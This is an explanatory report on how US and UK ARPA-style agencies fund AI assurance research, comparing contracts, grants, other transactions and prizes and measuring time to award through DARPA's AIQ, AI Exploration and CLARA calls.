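# Contracts, Grants and Prizes in ARPA-Style AI Funding: How Fast Awards Are Made and Who Can Receive Them

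## How a research award is made, and how its speed is measured

In ARPA-style funding, a government agency hires a technical expert for a fixed term, gives that person a budget and a problem, and lets them choose which outside teams will work on it. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958 and which is now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Agencies of this kind now pay for AI assurance, which means producing evidence that an AI system will behave as required and developing methods for producing that evidence. A team that wants to do this work must apply, be selected and negotiate an agreement before it receives any money. How long this takes, and which teams can complete the process, depends on several factors that people tend to conflate, including the legal form of the agreement, staffing, budgets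 and haggling over terms.

### The agencies and their programme managers

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes the "DARPA model" as a flat organisation whose programme managers have limited tenure and the autonomy to take risks on new ideas. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, they conceive, plan and oversee the agency's research, and typically stay for less than five years. Time spent on contracting comes out of that short term, and eight months would take up about 13% of a full five years.

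The manager shares the power to select projects. Under DARPA's (2023) guide to broad agency announcements (BAAs), which are open calls for research ideas, the programme manager recommends proposals for funding. The manager may overrule a reviewer who disliked a proposal, but must write down why. A second person, usually the director of the manager's office, then approves the recommendations or makes a different choice, and a contracting officer negotiates the agreement.

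DARPA is the oldest and largest of the three agencies covered here. The Congressional Research Service put its funding at $3.5 billion in fiscal year 2021. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies but does not deploy the results itself. Its programme managers also serve limited terms. It released five new AI-focused programmes in April 2026 (IARPA, 2026). The *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* established the UK's counterpart, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), as a statutory corporation with "a tolerance to failure". ARIA works outside ordinary procurement law, and Science|Business counts it among several newer agencies that follow DARPA's model at least in part. It received at least £1 billion in the UK government's Spending Review of June 2025. ARIA calls its programme managers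 Programme Directors and the people it funds Creators.

### Two examples of assurance work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, does one kind of assurance work by experiment. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI staff assembled tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained computer system. They timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. They then used each model's success rate to work out the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes, under a cap on how much text the model could process per task. A government needs this kind of evidence about what a system can do before it can judge whether the system's safeguards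 are adequate. The result holds only for tasks that resemble those in the test.

The other kind works by proof. Suppose an AI system controls the flow of power through an electricity grid. Researchers write down a mathematical model of the grid and a rule the controller must never break, such as keeping every line within its rated load. They then try to prove that the rule holds in every situation the model allows. A successful proof covers far more cases than any test could, but it depends on the accuracy of the model, and a real grid can do things the model leaves out. ARIA works in this area. ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?* lists "Mathematics for safe AI" among the research areas on which its Programme Directors build multi-year programmes.

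The two kinds of work suit different organisations. Testing of the first kind needs access to models, a lot of computation and paid security experts, whereas a mathematician could begin on the second kind with very little. An agency that wants both will deal with companies, universities and perhaps individuals, and will use more than one type of agreement.

### How an agency finds applicants, and what they sign

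A solicitation is the means by which an agency finds applicants. An instrument is the legal agreement that a successful applicant signs. Casual talk about funding speed mixes the two, as when someone compares "a BAA" with "a grant". A BAA is a solicitation, and under DARPA's guide a proposal sent in response to one may lead to any of four instruments:

- A procurement contract buys goods or services for the government's own direct benefit or use, on terms that follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US rulebook for federal purchasing.
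- A grant transfers money or something else of value to support a public purpose, and the agency expects no substantial part in the work.
- A cooperative agreement has the same purpose as a grant, except that the agency does expect to be substantially involved.
- An other transaction (OT) is an agreement outside both the FAR and the ordinary grant regulations, whose clauses the two sides can negotiate.

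A prize goes to whoever meets published criteria or performs best in a competition, generally after the work is done. The competition rules therefore cover much of what a solicitation and an agreement cover separately for other kinds of award.

ARIA separates the two in much the same way. Under its funding guidance, the type of agreement depends on the project and on whether the recipient is an "Enterprise", meaning an organisation that offers goods or services on a market, whether or not it makes a profit. An Enterprise gets a basic research grant for basic research and a research contract for more mature research and development. A recipient that is not an Enterprise, such as a university doing its ordinary research, gets a standard grant at either stage. Someone working outside any organisation gets a grant for individuals. The same university can count as an Enterprise for some of its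 work, such as when one of its units does commercial research for a drug company.

ARIA pays no profit on grants and caps profit on contracts at 10%. So a start-up and a university might answer the same call on the same day, both succeed, and then negotiate different documents with different terms. If the start-up signs a month later, the solicitation cannot be the reason, because both applicants went through the same one. The delay might be due to the instrument or to a missing cost spreadsheet.

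### From publication to signature

In this report, time to award means the number of days from the publication of a call to the signing of an agreement. It has three parts: the application window, from publication to the deadline for proposals; review, from the deadline to selection; and negotiation, from selection to signature.

According to DARPA's guide, a broad agency announcement (BAA) must give proposers at least 45 days to respond, a minimum set by the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). During that time, DARPA may invite abstracts, short descriptions of an idea that can save teams the effort of writing a full proposal DARPA doesn't want. The programme manager replies in writing within 30 days, encouraging or discouraging a full proposal. A discouraged team can normally still submit one.

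Review begins with checks for conflicts of interest. If DARPA expects any award above $2 million from a call for a specific programme, at least three government reviewers must read each eligible proposal. They judge it against the published criteria and do not rank it against other proposals. The programme manager does compare proposals, to build a set of projects that fits the budget and an acceptable level of risk. After the second official approves, DARPA sends the letters.

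Before a selected team can receive an award, DARPA must address any conflicts arising from the team's support work for the agency and any security risks it has identified in the research. It must also put together the funding request and the review file before the contracting officer can begin to negotiate. If DARPA wants to fund only part of a proposal, the team has to send a revised one.

Applicants also have work to do during negotiation. ARIA asks for a rough cost at the concept-paper stage and a cost summary at full proposal, but it requires a detailed monthly breakdown before signature unless the applicant has already supplied one. A researcher who applied without their employer's consent, but plans to do the work there, must get that consent before ARIA can formally agree the funding. A long negotiation may reflect a slow funder, a slow university legal office, or a worthwhile disagreement.

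### What "90 days" can mean

In an invented example, a funder publishes a call on 2 March with a deadline of 6 May, which gives applicants 65 days. Its director tells a conference that the agency "makes awards in 90 days". Listeners could understand this in three ways, each with a different signing date, depending on when they think the clock starts. The last row assumes that negotiation takes 85 days.

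| What the 90 days cover | Date of signature | Time to award |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to signature | 31 May | 90 days |
| Deadline to signature | 4 August | 155 days |
| Deadline to selection | 28 October | 240 days |

The director could be telling the truth in every row. Someone who compared the slogans of the first and third funders would call them equally fast, even though the third takes more than two and a half times as long.

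Other choices can also change the measured time. If a call has two stages, counting from the second deadline leaves out the first stage. A call that produces ten awards has ten signing dates, so a funder can quote the first, the last or the median. A call that the funder cancels has no signing date, so it is not included in any average.

A target poses a different problem, because it describes what a funder hopes to do or instructs its staff to do, rather than how long an award actually takes. DARPA's guide normally limits proposal reviews to two weeks, but lets the time vary with the number and complexity of the proposals. Those two weeks cover only the reviewers' part. With the shortest permitted window, they bring the total to 59 days before the programme manager makes a recommendation. A DARPA office aiming for signature 90 days after publication would have 31 days for the recommendation,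 its approval, the security checks and the negotiation. The guide sets no number of days for any of those steps. Checking whether a real programme meets such a schedule requires, for an actual award, the date the call came out and the date both parties signed.

### What a delay of months costs

These intervals matter partly because the AI systems under study keep changing while an award is being processed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures task lengths, and about 4 months when it includes Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models AISI had tested by then.

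If task length doubles every *d* months, then over a delay of *t* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of four months and a time to award of eight months, the factor is 2^(8/4), or 4. When the team signs its agreement, the systems it will study can handle tasks four times as long as they could when the call came out. For the funders in the table above, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.7 over the first funder's 90 days and about 3.9 over the third funder's 240 days.

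Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks a year later, which is three doublings in twelve months. At that rate, a call that appeared when the best systems could do three-hour tasks would lead to its first signed agreement when they could do 12-hour ones.

The factor of 4 is sensitive to the doubling time. AISI's February 2026 estimate for cyber tasks was 4.7 months, which gives a factor of about 3.3. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months, which gives a factor of 2. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

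There are also reasons to doubt the measure. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings for them, and the fitted curve rests on a small number of models. The cap on text makes results comparable but understates what the models can do. AISI says explicitly that its curve is not a prediction. Anthropic, which sells these systems, concedes that the trend may turn out to be an S-curve that flattens, though it thinks a stall unlikely. The two sources are not fully independent, since both draw on METR's measurements. The four-month figure is probably precise enough to show that eight months is a long time in this field, but not to support much finer calculations.

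How much less useful a research plan becomes when task length doubles depends on what the plan is for. A test suite can become outdated very quickly. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even under the cap on text, so those tasks can no longer show whether a later model is better. A team that proposed a similar suite and then waited eight months to sign might have to redesign it before starting. By contrast, a statistical method for bounding a system's failure rate from its test record does not depend on which model produced the record. The same is true of a technique for proving that a controller stays within its limits, although it may be harder to apply to a more capable system. The main problems with a slow award for such work are the ordinary ones of researchers taking other jobs and results arriving later.

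## A broad agency announcement: DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified

On 4 June 2024, DARPA's Information Innovation Office published a broad agency announcement (BAA) for Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), a programme to find mathematical guarantees about what generative AI systems can and cannot do. Public records give dates for two of the resulting contracts. Work under one began 339 days after the announcement was published, and DARPA awarded the other after 345 days. Most of that time came after the proposal deadline, and BAA rules determine only a small part of it.

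### What DARPA wanted to buy

The usual way to assess an AI model is to give it a set of questions and count the right answers, but it is hard to know how well the score predicts performance on other questions. DARPA's call, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), describes current methods as ad hoc and lacking a rigorous theory. Patrick Shafto, the programme manager, sees the problem as essentially mathematical, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Quantifying Generative AI in Defense Applications*.

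DARPA divided the problem into three levels. At the lowest, a team tries to predict a model's result on a test it has not yet been run on, and DARPA wants the prediction to fall within 5% of the actual value. At the next level, the prediction covers a whole class of problems and has to account for how abilities combine. At the highest level, the team starts with a class of problems, such as logical reasoning, and tries to predict which model or model design will handle it best.

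One of the tools DARPA suggested for the lowest level is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If the limit is *L*, then |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L*·|*x* − *y*| for any two inputs *x* and *y*. Suppose a tester has measured a model's score at *x* as 0.90 and proved that *L* is 0.5. For any input within 0.1 of *x*, the score must lie between 0.85 and 0.95, even if nobody has tested that input. It is hard to prove a value of *L* small enough to be useful for a large model, and to find a meaningful measure of distance between sentences.

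Teams in the programme's first technical area derive mathematics of this sort and write software to demonstrate it. Teams in the second area test the results at scale on open models such as Llama. An organisation could propose for both areas, but DARPA would not select it for both, even as a subcontractor, so no organisation tests its own theory. The research runs in two 18-month phases. Successful applicants could receive a procurement contract, a cooperative agreement or an other transaction, but not an ordinary grant.

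### Competition without a common specification

US law generally requires full and open competition for federal contracts. If an agency needs 500 laptops, it can publish a specification and compare the bids line by line. AIQ proposals are hard to compare this way because there is no shared list of requirements to score them against. One team might use algebraic geometry to study how a model's architecture limits it, while another might fit curves that relate a model's size to its performance.

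DARPA issued the call under two provisions of the FAR. Section 6.102(d)(2) counts the selection of research proposals as a competitive procedure if the agencyّ publishes a general announcement that states its research interests and selection criteria and invites every capable source, and puts the proposals through peer or scientific review. Section 35.016 sets the procedure and limits it to research and to development that is not tied to a specific system or piece of hardware. According to DARPA's guide, an agency may use a BAA only when it can reasonably expect worthwhile proposals that take different approaches. DARPA would have needed another type of solicitation to get a testing tool built to its own design.

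The legal test of competition therefore mostly concerns who may apply and how the agency judges them. AIQ was open to all responsible sources, American or foreign, although foreign participants had to comply with export controls and security rules. DARPA reserved no part of it for small businesses, saying it was impractical to split off separate pieces of the research for them.

Applicants still compete for money. The first amendment to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) warned that the agency might not fund every proposal it found acceptable. Because proposals are not ranked against each other, reviewers can finish evaluating one before the next arrives. Calls that stay open all year depend on this, though it makes little difference to calls with a single deadline.

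These are the rules that applied when DARPA published the call. The US government began rewriting the FAR in 2025, after the AIQ deadline had passed. DARPA's *HR001126S0010 Amendment 01*, a 2026-series call for a programme on decentralised AI, again offers procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions.

### Approval of the call

Before a call is published, the programme manager drafts it from a standard template and, under DARPA's guide, at least eight other officials or offices must review it. They include the director of the technical office, the security directorate, public affairs, the lawyers, the small-business office and the contracting officer. The head of contracts management, or someone acting for them, gives final approval. If foreign teams might take part, the manager has to settle that question with the security staff early and obtain any permission needed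 from other departments.

DARPA must also plan the review before it publishes a call. A signed memorandum must name the people who will read the proposals and give a proposed schedule. The guide doesn't set a number of days for these steps. Time to award is counted from publication, so a call could be delayed for months beforehand without adding to that figure.

### The application window and the abstract

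DARPA planned to give applicants 70 days to submit full proposals. It held an information day on 14 June and set deadlines of 25 June for abstracts and 13 August for proposals, but later extended both. GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a grants website's summary of the fourth amendment, gives 28 June for abstracts and 20 August for proposals. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, lists both the original and revised proposal deadlines. Applicants therefore had 77 days, 32 more than the FAR minimum.

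DARPA's replies to abstracts are normally only advice, but for AIQ every applicant had to send a two-page abstract, and only those whom DARPA encouraged could submit a full proposal. DARPA's guide permits this if the call describes the process clearly. The first version of the AIQ call gave criteria only for full proposals. An amendment issued the same day added criteria for abstracts: the technical approach, the team's ability and the level of effort. An abstract passed if its positive aspects outweighed its negative ones.

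Screening abstracts first saves rejected teams from writing a long document and DARPA from reading it, but it leaves the teams that pass less time to write their full proposals. If the programme manager took the full 30 days to reply, a team that sent its abstract on 28 June would have heard back on 28 July, with 23 days left to write a technical volume and complete DARPA's cost spreadsheet. A company with proposal-writing staff could start before the reply came and accept that the work might be wasted. AIQ also needed mathematicians, and starting early would be harder for one whose university had never dealt with DARPA.

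### Review and selection

Before reviewers start reading proposals, the contracting officer must check that each one follows the instructions, and the review team must hold a kick-off meeting. At the meeting, anyone who has not recently had the agency's ethics briefing receives it, and every member declares any conflicts of interest in writing.

A conflict of interest over one proposal can delay all the others. Some DARPA staff are on loan from universities, and DARPA's guide gives the example of a person on loan from Stanford, who may not review a proposal from Stanford. If that person manages the programme, a delegate handles the Stanford proposal instead. The delegate must present it to the approving official, and the official must decide on it, before the programme manager may present any other proposal. The guide suggests that offices name delegates in advance to reduce the delay.

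Reviewers must write out strengths and weaknesses under each criterion, rather than just "Excellent." DARPA also allows a shorter method, in which the reviewers take notes, discuss each proposal as a group and sign a single form. If a reviewer wants to ask an applicant what a passage means, the contracting officer must first approve the email in writing or be present for the call. The applicant may clarify the passage but may not add anything the proposal should have contained.

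After the two-week review, the programme manager usually briefs the approving official, who can accept the manager's recommendations, ask for some proposals to be reviewed again, withdraw the money, or direct the manager to cancel and reissue the call. Every outcome except the first would add to the delay.

### Negotiation

In DARPA's AIQ call, the government reserves the right to choose the award instrument, which starts to affect the schedule after selection. If DARPA selects a team for a cooperative agreement to do fundamental research, meaning work whose results the team would ordinarily publish, it must assess the team's senior staff for undue foreign influence and resolve any concerns before the final award. For a procurement contract, DARPA and the team must negotiate under the FAR's pricing rules.

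Negotiations under either instrument can take longer if the research does not count as fundamental. DARPA expected AIQ to consist of fundamental research and did not plan to restrict publication, but it alone decides whether a particular proposal qualifies. A team whose work does not qualify must change its statement of work or agree to restrictions, which a university might well find unacceptable.

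Negotiation also starts later if DARPA wants only part of a project. Under the agency's guide, the approving official should not sign the funding request until the team has sent revised costs.

### The first awards with known dates

The award with the clearest date went to SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a copy of the government's award notice, lists an award of $1,768,725 on 15 May 2025. That was 345 days after DARPA published the call and 268 days after the final deadline for proposals.

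Kitware, a software company in New York State, received a contract in the same month. HigherGov's *HR001125CE017* (2025) gives 9 May, 339 days after publication, as the date work could start, but doesn't give a signature date. Kitware's job is to test the other teams' theories. Its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a toolkit, MAGNET, that will compare the theories' predictions with the measured behaviour of models on large datasets.

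Kitware published that announcement on 18 December 2025, more than seven months after the contract began, and did not give an award date. Using the announcement to date the award would give 562 days instead of about 339. Performers announce awards when they choose, so contract records are much better evidence of award dates.

DARPA had told applicants to assume a start date of 15 January 2025 in their budgets, 225 days (more than seven months) after it published the call. Kitware started 114 days after the assumed date, and SRI's award came 120 days after it. Neither record gives the date of DARPA's selection letters, so it is unclear how much of the wait went on review and how much on negotiation. If the reviewers kept to their two weeks, review took about 5% of the 268 days between the deadline and SRI's award. The rest could have gone on approvals, waiting for funds, revising costs or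 negotiation.

The two awards are also a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Kitware mentions "a large number of performer teams" on AIQ, and some may have signed earlier. Both dated awards are procurement contracts, so they cannot show whether a cooperative agreement or an other transaction in the same programme took less time. Establishing how fast DARPA usually is would require the signing dates of a whole year's awards.

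Kitware signed a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. The government reimburses the company's allowable costs and adds a fee that does not change if the costs do, so the two sides have to agree on a cost estimate as well as on the research. According to HigherGov, the contract could be worth up to $3,715,656 over three years, but it runs for only 18 months unless DARPA extends it. HigherGov also shows that DARPA had committed about $893,000 by 20 May 2025, so signing gave Kitware access to roughly a quarter of the maximum.

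The same record lists 13 bids under full and open competition but does not show whether they were for one technical area or both. The count presumably excludes teams that failed at the abstract stage. Kitware is officially a small business, so its award shows that a smaller firm could win an AIQ contract without money reserved for small businesses. However, it had already worked on DARPA programmes about explainable and responsible AI.

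If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about sevenfold in 345 days. Such growth matters more to AIQ's evaluators than to its mathematicians. In June 2024 DARPA named the models to test as Llama and a choice of Phi-2, Stable Diffusion and a few others. By the end of 2025, Kitware was planning to check the theories against "current, full-scale AI models".

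### Calls for one programme and calls open all year

AIQ's call was for a single programme, with a fixed deadline and a common schedule for the teams. DARPA may post such a call for up to 180 days. Each of its technical offices also runs an office-wide BAA for its general interests and normally reissues it every year. Sweetspot's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a listing of federal opportunities, includes several of these office-wide BAAs. One, from the Defense Sciences Office, was accepting proposals on a rolling basis until 26 September 2025.

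A researcher who missed the AIQ deadline could apply to the Information Innovation Office's office-wide call, but not with an AIQ proposal. DARPA asks applicants to that call to avoid duplicating its current programmes, so an idea for AI assurance would have to differ enough from AIQ to justify separate funding. Applicants can choose when to apply, and the review may be lighter. If DARPA expects an award of $2 million or less, the approving official can allow a single reviewer, who may be the programme manager. The same exception applies to a programme's call only if DARPA expects all awards under that call to be that small.

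For an office-wide call, the useful measure of time to award is the number of days from submission to signature, not from publication to signature. DARPA published *Microsystems Technology Office (MTO) Office-wide* (2024) on 9 May 2024 and, according to Sweetspot, accepted full proposals until 9 May 2025. If a team applied on the last day and signed 60 days later, its time to award counted from publication would be 425 days, including the 365 days before it applied.

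### How fast a BAA can be

DARPA has tried to make awards much faster while still using BAAs. Its biggest departure from the AIQ timetable was Seedling Week, a March 2024 event for small exploratory projects, which DARPA calls seedlings. According to the amended notice, as copied by SAM Daily (2024), DARPA planned to make awards "on the spot", the same day teams presented their ideas.

DARPA (2024), the original call, set a tight schedule. DARPA published the call on 31 January and wanted abstracts by 14 February. It promised to send invitations by 23 February, nine days later, although its guide allowed 30 days. Proposals were due on 18 March, which the amended notice moved to 19 March, and teams were to present by video in the week of 25 March. DARPA expected to make up to six awards, as procurement contracts or as other transactions that pay a fixed sum for each milestone.

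| Interval | AIQ, award to SRI | Seedling Week, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to abstracts | 24 days | 14 days |
| Publication to proposals | 77 days | 48 days |
| Proposals to award | 268 days | 6 to 10 days |
| Publication to award | 345 days | 54 to 58 days |

The Seedling Week figures are intentions, since both documents predate the presentations and cannot show whether DARPA signed anything on the day. They show that its lawyers and contracting staff were willing to publish a timetable of about eight weeks for a BAA. Applicants still had 48 days, three more than the minimum. Almost all the time saved came after the deadline, where the FAR's rules for BAAs require a scientific review but don't require it to be long.

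AIQ could not simply have copied the timetable. A seedling is a small, largely self-contained project, whereas AIQ had to assemble teams for three years of joint work under agreements that oblige them to share information. Signing on the day of a presentation also requires the reviewers, the approving official and the contracting officer to be available at once, with the paperwork ready. DARPA can arrange that for six awards in one week, but it would probably need more contracting staff to do it for every programme.

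An event that DARPA's Biological Technologies Office held for AI projects provides firmer evidence that DARPA can sign on the same day. Applicants sent white papers, and DARPA reports that the selected teams received research other transactions of $100,000, $200,000 or $300,000. Fixed sizes leave little to negotiate about cost. The event also seems to have reached new people, since 70% of participants reported that they had never worked with DARPA before, though the share among the winners could be quite different. Because an other transaction falls outside the FAR, the event does not show how quickly DARPA could sign a contract like SRI's.

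For larger projects, the Biological Technologies Office has an accelerated option for awards of up to $2 million. It applies only if the proposer accepts terms that DARPA has set in advance, and DARPA then commits to making the award within 30 days of the selection notice. SRI's AIQ award was within the $2 million limit, but Kitware's was above it. An accelerated award could come 89 days after publication if the window were the legal minimum of 45 days, reading took two weeks, and the programme manager and approving official decided immediately.

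The commitment covers only the last of the three intervals, so a team could still wait months for the notice that starts the 30 days. It also applies only if the performer gives up the chance to negotiate. A start-up with no legal department may be glad to do so, but a university whose policies conflict with one of the preset clauses would have to negotiate through the ordinary process, even if DARPA were ready to sign.

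## Other transactions: from AI Exploration in 2018 to CLARA in 2026

Some DARPA calls give every applicant the same model agreement, and every winner signs an other transaction (OT). DARPA has used these calls for AI research since 2018 and aims to make awards three or four months after publishing a topic. Awards under CLARA, a 2026 call for AI assurance research, were due after 126 days, whereas SRI's AIQ contract took 345. The OT itself probably explains only a small part of that gap, because these calls also use small awards, standard documents and fixed payments, none of which requires an OT.

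### What an OT leaves out

Congress first gave DARPA temporary authority to use OTs for research in 1989. It later made the authority permanent, extended it to the whole Department of Defense and expanded it to cover prototypes and production, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The two sections of title 10 of the US Code that now matter to researchers are section 4021, which covers basic, applied and advanced research, and section 4022, which covers prototype projects.

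Under section 4022, a prototype can be a proof of concept, a model or a new defense use of a commercial technology, so a team that writes software to demonstrate a theorem may well qualify. DARPA chose section 4022 for CLARA even though the programme's web page, *CLARA* (2026), describes the work as fundamental research. If a team wins its OT in a competition and completes the prototype, section 4022 also lets the Department pay it for production without another competition, which is more useful to a company with a testing product than to a mathematician.

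A FAR contract comes with standard clauses, many of them compulsory, whereas the two sides of an OT can negotiate the terms from scratch. Companies that avoid defense work have told GAO that they worry about rights to their intellectual property, the time it takes to get a contract, and the need for an accounting system that only the government requires. An OT that pays for results can remove the need for that system. Kitware, whose AIQ contract reimburses its costs, has to record them in a form the government accepts. A start-up with an OT might instead receive $200,000 when it delivers a working demonstration, whatever the demonstration cost.

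The FAR's minimum of 45 days for applicants to respond does not apply to OTs either. Other steps can still delay an award. Under DARPA's *Disruptioneering* (2025), the standing announcement that governs CLARA, DARPA must first finish its foreign-influence checks on fundamental research. A new applicant may need up to a month to register with the government. Very large projects also need extra approvals. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, an unofficial copy of section 4022 updated in September 2026, lists the first threshold as $100 million, far more than any AI award discussed here.

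### Conditions for a prototype OT

The Department may use an OT for a prototype only if the project meets at least one of four conditions, which GAO sets out:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
- Every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional defense contractor.
- Industry pays a set share of the cost.
- A senior procurement executive approves the OT because of exceptional circumstances.

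A start-up or a nonprofit university that applies alone should normally meet the first condition. A large defense company can meet it by bringing in a partner that supplies an important new technology or does a significant amount of the work. Without such a partner, it will probably have to share the cost, and DARPA sets the minimum share at one-third of each phase. CLARA's $2 million ceiling includes the performer's own contribution, so a company that relied on cost sharing would have to contribute at least $666,667 to a full-sized project and could receive at most $1,333,333.

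One CLARA applicant asked DARPA to confirm that there was no cost-share requirement. DARPA replied only that cost sharing "may be required in certain situations" (*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, 2026). The requirement depends on who is in the team, so an applicant can't work out what the project will cost it until it knows its partners.

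A firm counts as "nontraditional" if it has not recently done defense work under full cost accounting rules, so large, established companies can qualify. GAO classifies Microsoft and AstraZeneca as nontraditional, and they received about $1.7 billion and $1.5 billion respectively through OTs between fiscal years 2021 and 2024.

### AI Exploration and its 90-day target

DARPA announced AI Exploration on 20 July 2018 to seek new theory and applications that would overcome the limits of rule-based systems and statistical learning. According to DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), researchers would start work within three months of a topic's announcement, receive up to $1 million and establish within 18 months whether an idea was feasible. DARPA modelled the process on Disruptioneering, which its Defense Sciences Office was already using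 for quick, exploratory projects.

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2019), the announcement for the programme's second year, shows how DARPA hoped to do this. It stayed open for a year and contained the general rules, proposal templates and a model agreement, but nobody could submit a proposal to it directly. DARPA then published each topic in a short notice under it. Its lawyers and contracting staff could settle the common terms once, so each notice needed only the technical goals, the deadline and anything specific to that topic.

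The model agreement also means that some of the negotiation happens earlier. AI Exploration applicants had to read it before submitting a proposal. Under the 2025 Disruptioneering announcement, applicants who want changes send an edited copy with their proposal, so DARPA can see a university's objections before it selects the project. But every applicant with objections has to pay for legal advice, including those that DARPA turns down.

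The $1 million ceiling left the two sides less to disagree about. DARPA also split each project into a feasibility study of roughly three to nine months and a proof of concept of nine to 15 months. It could fund only the study at first, so an office unsure about an idea could start work before deciding whether the whole project was worth the money.

The team and DARPA agreed on a list of fixed milestones and a price for each, and DARPA paid when the team achieved them. The price had to be reasonable, but DARPA did not have to check and reimburse each cost as the work went on. If an experiment takes twice as many hours as planned, the team bears the extra cost. In uncertain research, "report whether the method works on these three systems" is a much safer milestone for the team than "prove the theorem", because a negative result still earns the payment.

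DARPA aimed to make awards within 90 days of posting a topic. It also spoke of going from "idea inception" to exploration in that time. A footnote in the 2025 Disruptioneering announcement defines idea inception as the date DARPA posts the notice, so the 90 days do not include earlier preparation.

DARPA may have expected to miss the target at times. The 2019 announcement let the agency drop a selected proposal if the two sides failed to agree within 90 days and the applicant was slow to supply information. Topics were open for at least 30 days, so a 90-day negotiation would bring the total to at least 120 days, even without any time for review. After a year of AI Exploration, DARPA still described 90 days as its "intent" for future topics. Checking whether it met that target would require comparing each topic's posting date with the signing dates of its awards.

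### What CLARA is trying to build

CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) combines machine learning, which finds patterns in data, with automated reasoning, which draws conclusions from written rules and can prove each one. Grosof (2026) gives the example of a rule that a military system must not choose a target too close to a school bus. Developers usually train a neural network to recognise objects and then attach a separate program to check its output against such rules. Benjamin Grosof, who manages CLARA, wants the rules to be part of the learning system, so that each decision comes with a proof that non-logicians can follow.

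Such a proof would show that a decision follows from the rules and the system's interpretation of the scene. If the neural network misidentifies the bus as a lorry, the decision could be disastrous even if the proof is valid. When an applicant raised a related problem, DARPA answered that systems should produce probabilities along with information about how far to trust them, such as upper and lower bounds.

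Probabilities make the computation much harder. Suppose a system has to reason about 600 statements, each either true or false. A complete table of how likely every combination is would need 2^600 entries, which is more than 10^180. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the system can store a table for each group and multiply:

p(*X*₁, …, *X*₆₀₀) = p(*X*₁, …, *X*₁₀) × p(*X*₁₁, …, *X*₂₀) × … × p(*X*₅₉₁, …, *X*₆₀₀)

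Each table has 2^10 entries, so the total is 60 × 1,024, or 61,440, which an ordinary laptop can handle easily. The method depends on the groups being independent, but cameras in the same fog are likely to fail together. An applicant pointed out that nobody may know the structure in advance, and that learning it could bring back the original difficulty. DARPA replied that learning the structure was one of the programme's challenges, but disagreed that it would necessarily make the computation intractable.

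In the first phase, each team developing a method must combine at least one kind of machine learning with at least one kind of automated reasoning. Its system must be fully verifiable, with an error rate no higher than the best existing system's. The second phase requires a second kind of machine learning, and the limits on computing time, which first applied only to using the system, also apply to training it. Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* gives the phases' lengths as 15 and 9 months. Another group of performers builds a software library from the teams' tools.

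### CLARA's calendar

DARPA published CLARA on 10 February 2026. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* gives the original proposal deadline as 10 April, and Granted AI, a vendor's blog, gives the original award target as 9 June. By 11 March, DARPA had moved the deadline to 17 April and the award target to 16 June, with work to start on 22 June.

| Interval | AI Exploration, 2019 target | CLARA, original plan | CLARA, amended plan |
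|---|---|---|---|
| Publication to proposals | At least 30 days | 59 days | 66 days |
| Proposals to award | At most 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Publication to award | 90 days | 119 days | 126 days |

The extra week took CLARA past both limits in the Disruptioneering announcement, under which a topic may stay open for at most 60 days and DARPA promises an award in less than 120 days. DARPA moved the June date rather than keep it by reviewing proposals faster. AI Exploration also left DARPA about 60 days after the deadline if a topic stayed open for the minimum of 30. So the longer period promised in 2025 seems mostly to give applicants more time, with about the same time for DARPA.

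If reviewers took the usual two weeks, only 46 of the 60 days would remain to choose the projects, approve the money, finish the security assessments and agree on terms. DARPA had not fixed the number of awards in advance, and its contracting office would have much more work in June with 16 agreements to negotiate than with four.

Applicants had to work quickly too. DARPA held its information session on 19 February and wanted abstracts by 2 March, 11 days later. One applicant asked whether that date was correct. But the abstract had only one page of technical content and, unlike AIQ's, was optional.

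Some applicants were confused despite the standard documents, and DARPA had answered more than 50 questions by 11 March. One applicant could not tell whether the price ceiling was $2 million or $1.94 million, because DARPA had set aside up to $60,000 of each team's ceiling for winning two hackathons and had told teams to budget as if they would win both. Another asked whether universities could accept an OT, and DARPA said they could. In April, the month proposals were due, DARPA (2026) issued a second amendment with a complete list of required attachments.

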